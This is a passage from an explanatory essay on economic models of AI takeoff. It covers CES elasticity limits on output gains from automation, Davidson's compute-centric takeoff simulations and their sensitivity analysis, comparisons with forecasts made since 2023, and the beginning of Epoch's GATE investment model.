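AI could also do far more of each task than people do. In the CES form, output is the average of X^ρ over all tasks, raised to the power 1/ρ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero as X grows. With unlimited AI, the automated tasks therefore drop out of the average. What is left is a fraction 1 − x of the tasks, each done 1/(1 − x) times as much as before:

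Y = [(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ) = (1/(1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ))

This is the maximum gain. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of tasks automated | AI keeps up with people | Unlimited AI, σ = 0.3 | Unlimited AI, σ = 0.5 | Unlimited AI, σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 7.2 | 16 | 64 |
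| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Davidson uses a σ of two thirds, which makes the exponent 3. His ranges for the first three rows are 1.2 to 2, 2 to 8 and 4 to 60, which match the table apart from rounding.

Automating the last few tasks raises output the most. With σ = 2/3, automating the first 20 percent of tasks at most doubles output, while going from 95 to 99 percent multiplies the maximum gain by 125. The choice of σ also matters more as automation proceeds. With 20 percent of tasks automated, output can rise by a factor of at most 1.4 if σ = 0.3 and 2 if σ = 2/3. With 95 percent automated, the two maximums differ by a factor of more than 100.

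It takes a lot of AI work to bring output close to its maximum. Suppose AI has automated half the tasks, σ is two thirds, and the AI does ten times as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining one. Output is then 4.6 times its original level. If the AI does a hundred times as much, output is 6.6 times its original level, short of the maximum of 8. With σ at 0.5, the maximum is only 4, but output reaches 3.6 times its original level when the AI does ten times as much of each task as people do.

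Better AI can therefore raise output by doing more work on the tasks it has already automated or by taking over new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research, gives each effect its own parameter. When output is near its maximum, only automating new tasks raises it much. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent, the maximum rises by about 1/(1 − σ) percent, or 3 percent when σ is two thirds.

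Davidson applies the same formulas to research, replacing output with the amount of research done in a year. If AI automates half of all research tasks, that amount at least doubles. But this is only the immediate effect on progress, which later slows because new ideas become harder to find.

### When everything else stays the same

Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain in output from the automated tasks' share of costs rather than from the number of tasks. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at one group of tasks while the rest of the economy stays the same.

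Let s be the first group's share of all costs. In a competitive economy, s is also the group's share of the total of X^ρ, with each task weighted by its importance. Infinite productivity removes the group from this total and leaves a fraction 1 − s. Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives

output after / output before = (1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

For a small s, the percentage gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ). When σ is 0.5, this is just s.

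Software makes up about 2 percent of US output. If σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would therefore raise output by about 2 percent. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti take workers' share of output to be two thirds and assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third. With the same σ, infinitely productive AI for all cognitive tasks would raise output by 50 percent.

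| σ | Gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 2/3 | 4% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti's main value for σ in March 2026 was 0.3. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth*, a critical blog post from July 2026, gives their value as 0.2, which would nearly halve the gain from cognitive work. If σ were 1, the gain would be infinite in both columns.

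An advantage of this formula is that national accounts record costs, while nobody directly observes the fraction of tasks that machines do. But an input's cost share also depends on how cheap it has already become. Computers accounted for 4.3 percent of US private business income at their peak in the late 1990s, so with σ at 0.3, making them infinitely productive would have raised output by 1.9 percent. Their share is now 3.0 percent, and the same change would add only 1.3 percent, because the economy has already had much of the benefit of cheap computing.

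### Why the two formulas differ

If every task is equally important and has the same number of workers, the automated tasks' share of costs equals their share of tasks, so s = x. The exponents in the two formulas for unlimited AI then differ by exactly one:

1/(1 − σ) − σ/(1 − σ) = 1

Davidson's maximum is therefore Jones and Tonetti's gain multiplied by 1/(1 − x), which is the gain from moving displaced workers to the remaining tasks. With half the tasks automated and σ at two thirds, unlimited AI raises output fourfold even if the displaced workers do nothing. If they move, each remaining task has twice as many workers, and output reaches eight times its original level.

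Output can rise much more when workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Jones and Tonetti write that infinitely automating 95 percent of tasks would raise output by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3.6 when σ is 0.3. If people had been doing those tasks and all moved to the remaining 5 percent, the factor would be 72. Jones and Tonetti allow for this movement in their analysis of past growth, where labour's productivity term rises with (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)), the same expression as Davidson's.

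The 50 percent gain in the cognitive-work example leaves out what the displaced half of the workforce could do instead. If they all move to physical work, the labour on physical tasks doubles, while machines keep the third of the economy they already run. With σ at 0.5, output then doubles. With σ at 0.3, it rises by 48 percent, compared with 19 percent without the move. If the extra workers could also add to what the machines do, output would rise by 125 percent with σ at 0.5.

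Jones and Tonetti's figures are therefore better estimates of how much output rises immediately after a sudden improvement in AI. Davidson's formula is better after people have changed jobs, as long as they can be productive in the remaining work.

### Tasks that only equipment can do

The Full Takeoff Model includes a second limit, set by the tasks that only machines and equipment can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise output about sixfold and progress in hardware research about a hundredfold.

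Jones and Tonetti's formula shows roughly what share of costs these guesses imply for equipment. With σ at two thirds, a limit of six implies that equipment accounts for about 41 percent of costs. If it accounted for half, the limit would be four. A limit of 100 for hardware research implies a share of 10 percent, or a larger share if equipment is easier to replace in that research than this σ assumes.

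The equipment limit makes the last few cognitive tasks much less important. The next table uses 41 percent for equipment and a σ of two thirds throughout. It assumes that AI is unlimited on the automated tasks and that displaced workers move to the remaining cognitive tasks.

| Share of cognitive tasks automated | Output without an equipment limit | Output with a fixed amount of equipment |
|---|---|---|
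| 20% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 8 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 64 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 8,000 | 5.8 |
| 100% | No limit | 6 |

With a fixed amount of equipment, automating the last 5 percent of cognitive tasks adds only about 3 percent to output. The enormous gains in the middle column therefore require equipment to expand along with AI. Once AI is plentiful and has automated all cognitive tasks, each doubling of equipment doubles output.

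Bayesian Investor argues that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. The post predicts that robots will be able to do general physical labour by about 2030, after which shortages of things like energy will mainly limit growth. But σ would still affect how much a shortage of power plants reduced output. Robots can relieve that shortage by building more plants, whereas a shortage of adult workers can't be fixed quickly.

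### Evidence from the wider economy

Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of how easily capital replaces labour as upper limits on σ. Two such estimates are 0.5 to 0.7 (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) and 0.4 to 0.5 (Young, 2025).

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, cites the same range from Oberfield and Raval but notes that their study covers traditional capital, not AI. The difference could be important because, in the model, cheaper AI raises demand for workers in formal jobs if the elasticity between AI and labour is below 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1.

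Computers are a closer comparison to AI. Jones and Tonetti suggest that economists may learn a lot about the effects of AI from the fall in computers' share of income since about 2000.

However, the size of the fall does not by itself support a σ of 0.3. If computers did a fixed set of tasks, their income share would change in proportion to (computing/output)^ρ. A tenfold rise in computing relative to output would then cut the share by a factor of more than 200 if σ were 0.3, or about three if σ were two thirds. Computers' actual share fell by less than a third from its peak, although computing became vastly more abundant.

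Computers also took over many new tasks during this period, which raised their share and offset some of the fall. The data therefore fit either a low σ with many new tasks or a σ close to 1 with few new tasks. To choose between these explanations, economists would need to know how many tasks computers took over.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

In AI research, the scarce input may be computing power for experiments. The Full Takeoff Model treats this computing power much like equipment, as something AI researchers cannot replace.

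Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out how much this could slow progress. It gives computing and researchers' thinking equal weight and holds the amount of computing fixed. An unlimited number of AI researchers could then speed up progress by at most

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is Jones and Tonetti's formula with s equal to one half. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.45 to 0.87. Progress could less than double in speed at the low end, but could become about 100 times faster at the high end.

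Direct evidence on σ is scarce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing per employee changed when wages rose relative to the price of computing. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to that price and a lab uses 2 percent more computing per employee as a result, σ is 2.

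The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing. But a realistic experiment takes more computing as AI models grow, so Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate that measured computing by the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models. The second estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not speed up progress.

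The two estimates differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests substitution if computing is getting cheaper, but dependence on experiments if each experiment is getting more expensive.

Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and the employee counts include people who do not do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts the same data on training computing on both sides of the second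 regression.

AI companies could provide much better evidence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI for research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Actual figures for spending on experiments would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption of one third.

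### Will AI be different from past technology?

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in the wider economy. Most economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changes only about twofold, while AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. The data also cover increases in the number of workers rather than in their intelligence or speed. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

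Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. This may not help if only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. However, Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, because fewer experiments would then have meant slower progress. It is weaker evidence against a σ of about 0.5, because labs also hired many more researchers during those years.

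Finally, Forethought finds the low limits implausible in themselves. It argues that unlimited superintelligent researchers would surely make progress more than ten times faster, for example by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. It concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, or σ between about 0.83 and 1. With a thousand times more research labour and the same computing, progress would be about 10 times faster at the bottom of that range and 32 times faster at the top. With 100,000 times more labour, it would be about 20 and 316 times faster. This argument depends on judgement about research that nobody has tried, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could defend a low limit.

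Longer-run studies also tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms need time to work out methods that suit a new mix of labour and capital. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI could make this adjustment in days or weeks. But in Jones and Tonetti's framework, part of the adjustment is machines taking over more tasks, which the gain formulas already include as a rise in x. Raising σ to reflect faster adjustment while also assuming rapid automation may therefore count the same change twice.

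Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the last few years of AI progress may have changed the economy-wide parameters that Jones and Tonetti estimate from decades of data. Even in Jones and Tonetti's scenario where AI breaks with the past, machines improve faster but σ stays at 0.3. One reply is that σ depends on how tasks fit together, regardless of who or what does them. A house needs both a design and a roof, and faster design does not make up for a missing roof. Still, firms might use AI to find ways of building that need less of the scarce work, which would raise σ. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them.

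Two of Coey's other objections do not depend on σ. One is that companies have a strong incentive to direct research at the tasks that limit their output. The other is that AI may help people do those tasks without replacing them. When AI is unlimited and people do all the remaining tasks, output is proportional to how much of that work people do. A tool that made everyone 20 percent faster at it would raise output by 20 percent, even if σ were very low.

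## How long the step from 20 to 100 percent takes in Davidson's model

Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap, which in his best guess is four orders of magnitude. The speed is the number of orders of magnitude by which effective compute in the largest training run grows each year:

years of takeoff = effective FLOP gap / yearly growth in effective compute

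The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that the step would take 11 to 15 years at the growth rates in Cotra's biological anchors report, which are 0.26 to 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson expects faster growth and reaches his own estimate in four stages.

| Stage | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation with human investment only | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model with human investment only | 12 years |
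| Full Takeoff Model with AI speeding up research | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

### Growth from human investment

The rough calculation assumes that investors have already "woken up" to AI's value. It then adds up the growth rates of the four quantities that make up effective compute in the largest training run. (The rates here are continuous, and a continuous rate of 230 percent a year is one order of magnitude a year.)

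| Quantity | Growth a year after wake-up |
|---|---|
| World spending on computing | 22% |
| Fraction of the world's chips used for the largest run | 72%, until it reaches a cap |
| FLOP per dollar | about 40% on average over the first eight years |
| Software efficiency | 31% |

These add up to about 165 percent a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, while the fraction of chips is rising. Once it stops rising, they add up to 93 percent, or 0.4 orders of magnitude.

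The *Takeoff speeds report* gets the 22 percent by averaging three loose comparisons: the growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC, the growth of munitions production in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. Davidson expects factories to be the bottleneck after wake-up, because buyers would pay for more chips than anyone could make.

The fraction of the world's chips used for the largest training run can rise much faster, but only for a limited time. Davidson thinks a single run could realistically use about 10 percent of the world's computing in a year. In 2022 that left room for the largest run to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and he expected this to shrink to between 10 and 100 by 2030. If a factor of ten is left when takeoff starts, using it up takes about three years, during which effective compute grows by 2.3 orders of magnitude. The remaining 1.7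 orders of magnitude take a little over four years at the slower rate, for a total of about seven and a half years, which Davidson rounds to eight. If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, effective compute would grow at the faster rate throughout, and takeoff would take less than three years.

For hardware, Davidson fitted a semi-endogenous growth model to past data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has recently been accompanied by about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Before 2008 the figure was about seven, so five may be too optimistic if returns keep falling. He guesses that research spending will grow by 17 percent a year after wake-up, which would eventually make FLOP per dollar grow by 88 percent a year.

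This acceleration is slow because the total includes decades of earlier spending. If spending has been growing by 5 percent a year, the total equals 20 years of spending at the current level. After eight years of 17 percent growth, the total is growing by only about 10 percent a year. Growth in FLOP per dollar therefore rises from about 26 percent a year at wake-up to about 55 percent eight years later.

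Software responds less to spending, and its efficiency doubles 1.25 times for each doubling of total research. Total research grows by 25 percent a year after wake-up, so software efficiency grows by 31 percent a year and doubles about every 2.2 years.

Human investment is less effective than this in the Full Takeoff Model. New chip designs take time to reach factories, and faster chip production takes time to enlarge the existing stock. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and hardware gets harder to improve as it approaches physical limits. These complications lengthen takeoff from 8 years to 12.

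### One step of the simulation

In Davidson's model, AI's own contribution shortens takeoff from 12 years to five. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the equations, which a program solves again at each small time step.

1. On the curve linking training compute to tasks, this is enough for AI to perform half of all cognitive tasks. The program checks that there are enough chips to replace the people who do them.
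2. The program divides workers, equipment and AI computing between three activities: producing goods and services, hardware research and software research. After wake-up, the share of the world's computing that runs AI for software research rises quickly to about 20 percent.
3. A separate CES production function gives the output of each activity. With half the tasks automated, software research gets between two and eight times as much done, if experiments do not hold it back. If people have also doubled their own research effort, the increase is between four and sixteen times.
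4. The research improves software and FLOP per dollar, and higher output raises investment. If world output grows by 7 percent a year instead of 3, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster.
5. The program multiplies the new levels of software, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the next largest training run, and the cycle starts again.

The model fixes the growth rates of population and general technology in advance, so AI speeds up research on AI and chips but not research in medicine or energy.

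Suppose automation makes software research four times as productive. Cumulative research, which had been growing by 25 percent a year, would then grow by 100 percent a year. Software would improve by 125 percent a year instead of 31, and double every seven months instead of every 27. Duplicated work would make the gain smaller, and the gain would fade as the cumulative total caught up with the faster pace of research.

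A simple calculation suggests why the feedback shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same share of tasks, and automating a share x multiplies the speed of progress by 1/(1 − x), Davidson's minimum gain. Progress is then 1.25 times as fast at 20 percent automation, twice as fast at 50 percent and ten times as fast at 90 percent. The step from 20 to 100 percent takes 40 percent as long as it would without AI, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. The close match is partly luck, because AI in the simulation can do much better than the minimum but speeds up spending less than it speeds up research.

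Most of the acceleration comes at the end. The next table gives median doubling times in years from Davidson's varied simulations.

| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

For AI to keep speeding up research when software doubles every 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, developers would have to put each new system to work almost immediately. Davidson partly allows for delays by narrowing the gap, but the external reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* points out that a narrower gap and a delay can produce very different paths. If fitting a new AI into a laboratory's work took six months, the last year of the simulation could not happen as the table describes.

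### Results of the 10,000 simulations

Davidson was unsure of almost every input, so he gave each one a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. In each simulation, the program draws a value for each input, which falls between the conservative value and the best guess half the time, and between the best guess and the aggressive value the other half.

The draws are also correlated. If investment grows quickly in one area of AI, it tends to grow quickly in the others. A high training requirement for AGI tends to come with a wider gap and slower growth in investment. Davidson thinks he made these correlations too strong, which would produce too many extreme results, but the limits on each input have the opposite effect.

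The table gives the length of takeoff in years. In the lower-requirement run, the median compute needed to train AGI is about 10^31 FLOP, instead of about 10^36.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, all cognitive tasks | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Main run, AI research tasks | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Lower requirement, all cognitive tasks | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower requirement, AI research tasks | 1.7 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
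| Davidson's own beliefs, all cognitive tasks | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own beliefs, AI research tasks | 1 | 5 | 25 |

"AI research" here covers both software and hardware. The median date for full automation is 2043 in the main run and 2034 with the lower requirement. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians for the main analysis, with a takeoff of 3.6 years and AGI in 2045, but the difference is tiny compared with the spread.

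The takeoff figures include only simulations that reach full automation before 2100, which excludes at least a tenth of the simulations in the main run. Simulations that are slow to reach AGI also tend to have slow takeoffs, so the full set would probably have a longer upper tail.

The median is shorter than the five years in the best-guess simulation for two reasons. Discarding draws in which AI already does too much narrows the typical gap, which shortens the median by about a year. The simulations also allow for the possibility that research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens it by about another year.

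The step from 20 to 100 percent takes longer for research tasks (4.3 years) than for all cognitive tasks (2.9 years) because AI reaches 20 percent of research tasks earlier, when it does too little research to speed up progress much. For example, AI might be able to automate 20 percent of research tasks in early 2035 but 20 percent of all cognitive tasks only in early 2037. By 2037, AI would be doing a large part of the research and progress would be fast, so it might be able to automate all research tasks in mid-2039 and all other cognitive tasks by the end of that year. The step would then take over four years for research tasks and under three for all cognitive tasks, even though AI reached both research milestones first.

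In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that when AI can automate 20 percent of all cognitive tasks, it will be able to do at least 20 percent of AI research, which would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. He guesses that automating 40 percent of AI research would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Davidson's own forecast of takeoff length has a similar median to the simulations but is more spread out. He raises the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year by about 10 percentage points, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, which the simulation cannot represent. He sees about a 6 percent chance of a jump near human ability equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. He otherwise makes takeoff about 30 percent longer to allow for delays and omitted work.

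Past AI progress in games is a reason to expect a slower step from 20 to 100 percent. Davidson cites research by the organisation AI Impacts showing that AI took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, Go and checkers. He replies that few people are paid to play at a beginner's level, so the range that matters for the economy is narrower. Those programs also had less investment and no AI helping to develop them. The argument about the narrower range is reasonable for Go, but Davidson's measure includes both low-paid office workers and top lawyers and engineers, who are much more skilled at many tasks.

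Takeoff ends when AI can do everything people can, and Davidson expects AI that greatly surpasses people less than a year later. He reasons that software efficiency already doubles about once a year and that AGI would increase research labour more than tenfold, so the next doubling would take about a month. In his simulation, however, software doubles only every two and a half years before wake-up, so a tenfold speed-up would give a doubling in three months. Long training runs or a shortage of computing for experiments could slow progress further.

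### Which assumptions matter most

Davidson ranked the inputs by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while keeping the others fixed. The compute required to train AGI has the largest effect on takeoff speed. A low requirement limits how wide the compute gap between 20 and 100 percent automation can be. It also means takeoff starts while the largest training run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap just by using more chips. In an extreme case, one company buys most of TSMC's output for a year and makes its next training run a hundred times larger.

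The size of the gap between the 20 and 100 percent thresholds is the second factor. A wider gap lengthens takeoff mostly by extending its slow early part, when AI does little of the research.

The third factor is the penalty for doing research in parallel. AI could supply millions of researchers at once, so the length of the step depends heavily on how well they can divide up the work. If progress rises with effort to the power of 0.7, a hundred times as much effort produces about 25 times as much progress, but only about six times as much if the power is 0.4. One critic expects a heavy penalty because rival companies would keep repeating each other's research, even if every researcher had an excellent AI assistant.

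Software returns, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research, come fourth. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers doubles whenever software efficiency does. With returns of 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.74 times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers finish that work in 87 percent of the time the previous doubling took, so progress keeps accelerating. With returns of 0.8, each doubling takes 2.4 times as much work, so progress slows unless hardware improves. Davidson's value of 1.25 is about half what the historical data suggest. With returns of 2.5, each doubling would take only 66 percent as long as the last.

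The fifth input is how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. The easier it is, the more of that research AI is already doing when takeoff begins. The next two inputs are the bottlenecks from research tasks that AI cannot yet do, and how much AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

This ranking depends on how wide a range Davidson chose for each input and on the values he used for the others. For example, room to use more of the world's chips matters a lot if the gap is two orders of magnitude, but much less if it is eight. Epoch AI ran the analysis and calls it "superficial". The reviewer suggested averaging each input's effect over many values of the others and testing pairs of inputs together. But the top two inputs would probably stay near the top, since the simulations with a lower training requirement also have much shorter takeoffs.

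### Why a slower takeoff can mean earlier AGI

If AGI takes 10^36 FLOP to train, widening the gap from four to six orders of magnitude lowers the compute needed to train AI that can do 20 percent of tasks from 10^32 to 10^30 FLOP. AI starts attracting investment and speeding up research much sooner. Takeoff is longer because it starts further from AGI, but AGI arrives earlier.

Davidson estimates in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that shortening takeoff, the step from 20 to 100 percent of tasks, by two years would delay AGI by three years if its training requirement stayed the same. AI would therefore reach 20 percent of tasks five years later, and the world would have weaker AI and slower research during those years.

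The trade-off depends on keeping the training requirement fixed. When the requirement can vary, slow takeoff usually goes with late AGI. Davidson's simulations of three combinations illustrate this:

| FLOP to train AGI | Effective FLOP gap | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 orders of magnitude | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 orders of magnitude | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 orders of magnitude | 2050 |

The wider gap makes AGI arrive somewhat earlier, but the higher requirement delays it by more. Based on the simulations, someone who learned only that takeoff would be slow would have reason to expect AGI later, even though the trade-off seems to suggest the opposite.

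One critic of the model argues that the trade-off can fail even with a fixed requirement, because whatever makes takeoff slow may also delay AGI in other ways. If firms find it very hard to hand over harder tasks to AI, the gap widens. The same difficulty could also make AI a poorer substitute for people in research, and make AI that thinks for a long time too expensive to use. The critic represents this by widening the gap from four to seven orders of magnitude, lowering ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25 and removing the option of longer thinking. Takeoff is then slower and AGI arrives later than in Davidson's best guess, although training AGI takes the same amount of compute.

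The change to ρ is plausible. With half of research tasks automated, it lowers the maximum increase in research from eight times to about 3.5 times, so AI's earlier start helps much less. Removing longer thinking is harder to justify. Longer thinking alone brings AGI forward by about five years in Davidson's best guess, and AI companies could afford expensive systems for their own research even if other firms could not. Still, the example shows that the trade-off describes the effect of changing one input, and evidence about the real world will often change several.

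The same critic questions Davidson's claim that takeoff will last more than ten years only if AGI is very hard to develop. In Davidson's simulations, takeoff usually lasts this long only if AGI requires at least 10^38 FLOP. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, it increases about ten-million-fold in ten years, so a longer takeoff implies a gap of at least seven orders of magnitude between 20 and 100 percent. But the harder tasks might need data that nobody has collected. Investors might then lose patience and spend less, and takeoff could take decades even with a moderate compute requirement. The simulation does not include data, and its investors never lose interest once they have woken up to AI's potential, so its results are not evidence against this possibility.

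### The forecasts and events since 2023

AI soon grew faster than Davidson assumed in 2023. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the cost of the largest training run of 2022 at about $10 million and forecasts a run costing about $4 billion in 2030, so spending roughly doubles every year. The table compares this and other inputs with the growth rates reported since.

| Growth a year | 2023 forecast, before wake-up | Later estimates |
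|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 2.1-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Physical compute in the largest run | 2.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Software efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute in the largest run | 3.7-fold | 12-fold |

The estimates of spending and effective compute come from Epoch AI and the later update of Davidson's simulation. The other two figures in the last column follow from these estimates if FLOP per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as Davidson assumed. The update puts the growth of effective compute in the original simulation even lower, at 2.5-fold a year.

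Spending grew only a little faster than forecast, and most of the difference comes from software. Davidson had estimated that AGI would arrive two to five years earlier if software progressed faster. At 2.5-fold growth, spending would reach $4 billion around the end of 2028, more than a year earlier than forecast.

If the largest training run kept growing twelvefold a year from the update's figure of 10^27 effective FLOP in late 2024, it would reach about 1.4 × 10^29 by the end of 2026. That is more than a hundred times what the 2023 forecasts imply. Investment also grew quickly without the wake-up that Davidson's best-guess simulation placed around 2034.

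Faster growth shortens takeoff. Twelvefold a year is 1.1 orders of magnitude, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take less than four years without help from AI, instead of eight. If AI's help still made takeoff 2.5 times shorter, it would last about a year and a half. But part of this growth comes from spending, which cannot keep increasing this fast. Davidson caps spending on a single training run at about 1 percent of world output, roughly $1 trillion, and spending that grew 2.5-fold a year would reach that cap around 2034. Some of the recent improvement in software may also have come from AI helping with research, in which case shortening takeoff by the full factor of 2.5 would count that help twice.

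The update's requirement for AGI, about 10^32 FLOP, is close to the median in Davidson's lower-requirement run, which has a median takeoff of 1.7 years even with his slower growth rates. If the requirement were still 10^36 FLOP and AI could do 20 percent of tasks at 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, the gap would be almost seven orders of magnitude. At the recent growth rate, closing it would take about six years without AI's help and two and a half with it. In both cases, takeoff would be no longer than Davidson's original median, as long as growth stays fast and AI helps as much as he expected.

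The share of research that AI can do would be a more direct test. In the update's central scenario, this share reaches 20 percent at the end of 2026, which would start takeoff for research tasks. In 2023, one user had already run the original simulation with a requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, a gap of two orders of magnitude and software returns of 2.5. The result was 4 percent of AI research automated in 2024, 32 percent in 2026 and full automation in mid-2028. The 2024 figure is within the update's range of 1 to 10 percent. But these shares are hard to measure, so even a large error in the 2026 figures might be hard to detect.

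The reviewer had suggested other tests. One was to start the simulation in 2012 and see whether it predicted the following ten years, but success would be weak evidence for the model because Davidson chose some inputs to fit those years. Another was to weight tasks by their value in 2000 or 2010 instead of 2020, which would test whether the choice of year affects the results.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* presents a newer model that does not use the share of tasks automated. It starts when AI has fully automated AI research and estimates how far and how fast software then improves. Its main inputs include the returns to software research, adjusted for duplicated work, and how much more efficient software can become before it reaches fundamental limits. As software approaches those limits, the returns fall and progress slows. Because the model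 starts at full automation, it does not need the effective FLOP gap or the curve linking compute to tasks, but it also does not estimate how long AI will take to automate AI research.

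## How investment decisions shape the transition in Epoch's GATE model

In Davidson's simulation, spending on AI grows at rates he chose in advance. In GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, a hypothetical planner chooses the spending, knowing from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task. With the default settings, the planner spends about a quarter of world output on AI in 2025, and the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, while people still do most tasks. Epoch AI considers the model better at showing how investment, automation and growth affect one another than at predicting amounts, and does not present these figures as forecasts.

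### What the planner decides

GATE has three parts. The first turns spending into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automated tasks into output, some of which pays for more computing.

Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, computer chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides effective compute between training AI and running it. The aim is to make consumption over time as valuable as possible, where the value of a year's consumption is

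population × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person and η is 1.45. The planner discounts the future by 5 percent a year. Because of η, an extra dollar also counts for less when people are richer: 37 percent as much if they consume twice as much, and under 4 percent as much if they consume ten times as much. This is a reason not to give up much consumption now for a far richer future, but the planner still invests heavily because full automation is worth so much.

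A program searches for the best plan because no formula gives it. The program starts with a guess for every year of a 160-year period and adjusts the guesses until the total value stops rising.

### From dollars to effective compute

A dollar of chips in early 2025 performs about 10^18 FLOP a year, and software efficiency multiplies that figure. But chips cost more when the world tries to add them quickly, because factories, equipment and materials run short. If the new chips in one year equal a fraction x of the existing stock, the default settings make the planner pay

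((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

times the normal price. Adding half the stock costs 3.75 times the normal price, adding as much as the whole stock costs 10 times, and adding twice the stock costs 39 times. About 30 percent of chips wear out each year, so even keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the normal price.

Spending on chips therefore has steeply diminishing returns. GATE starts with enough chips for 10^28 FLOP a year. By this formula, $200 billion adds about 1.3 × 10^28, while $25 trillion adds about 5.4 × 10^28, or roughly four times as many chips for 125 times as much money.

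Research improves chips and software, following the semi-endogenous equation with spending as the input. The exponent on spending, λ, is only 0.14, so a hundredfold increase in research spending makes progress less than twice as fast. Progress also slows as each technology approaches a ceiling, which by default is 100,000 times the 2025 level for hardware and 10,000 times for software.

### From effective compute to tasks

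GATE's curve for the automatable share β has three straight pieces on a logarithmic scale. The share stays at 10 percent until effective compute reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP, then rises steadily to 100 percent at 10^36.5:

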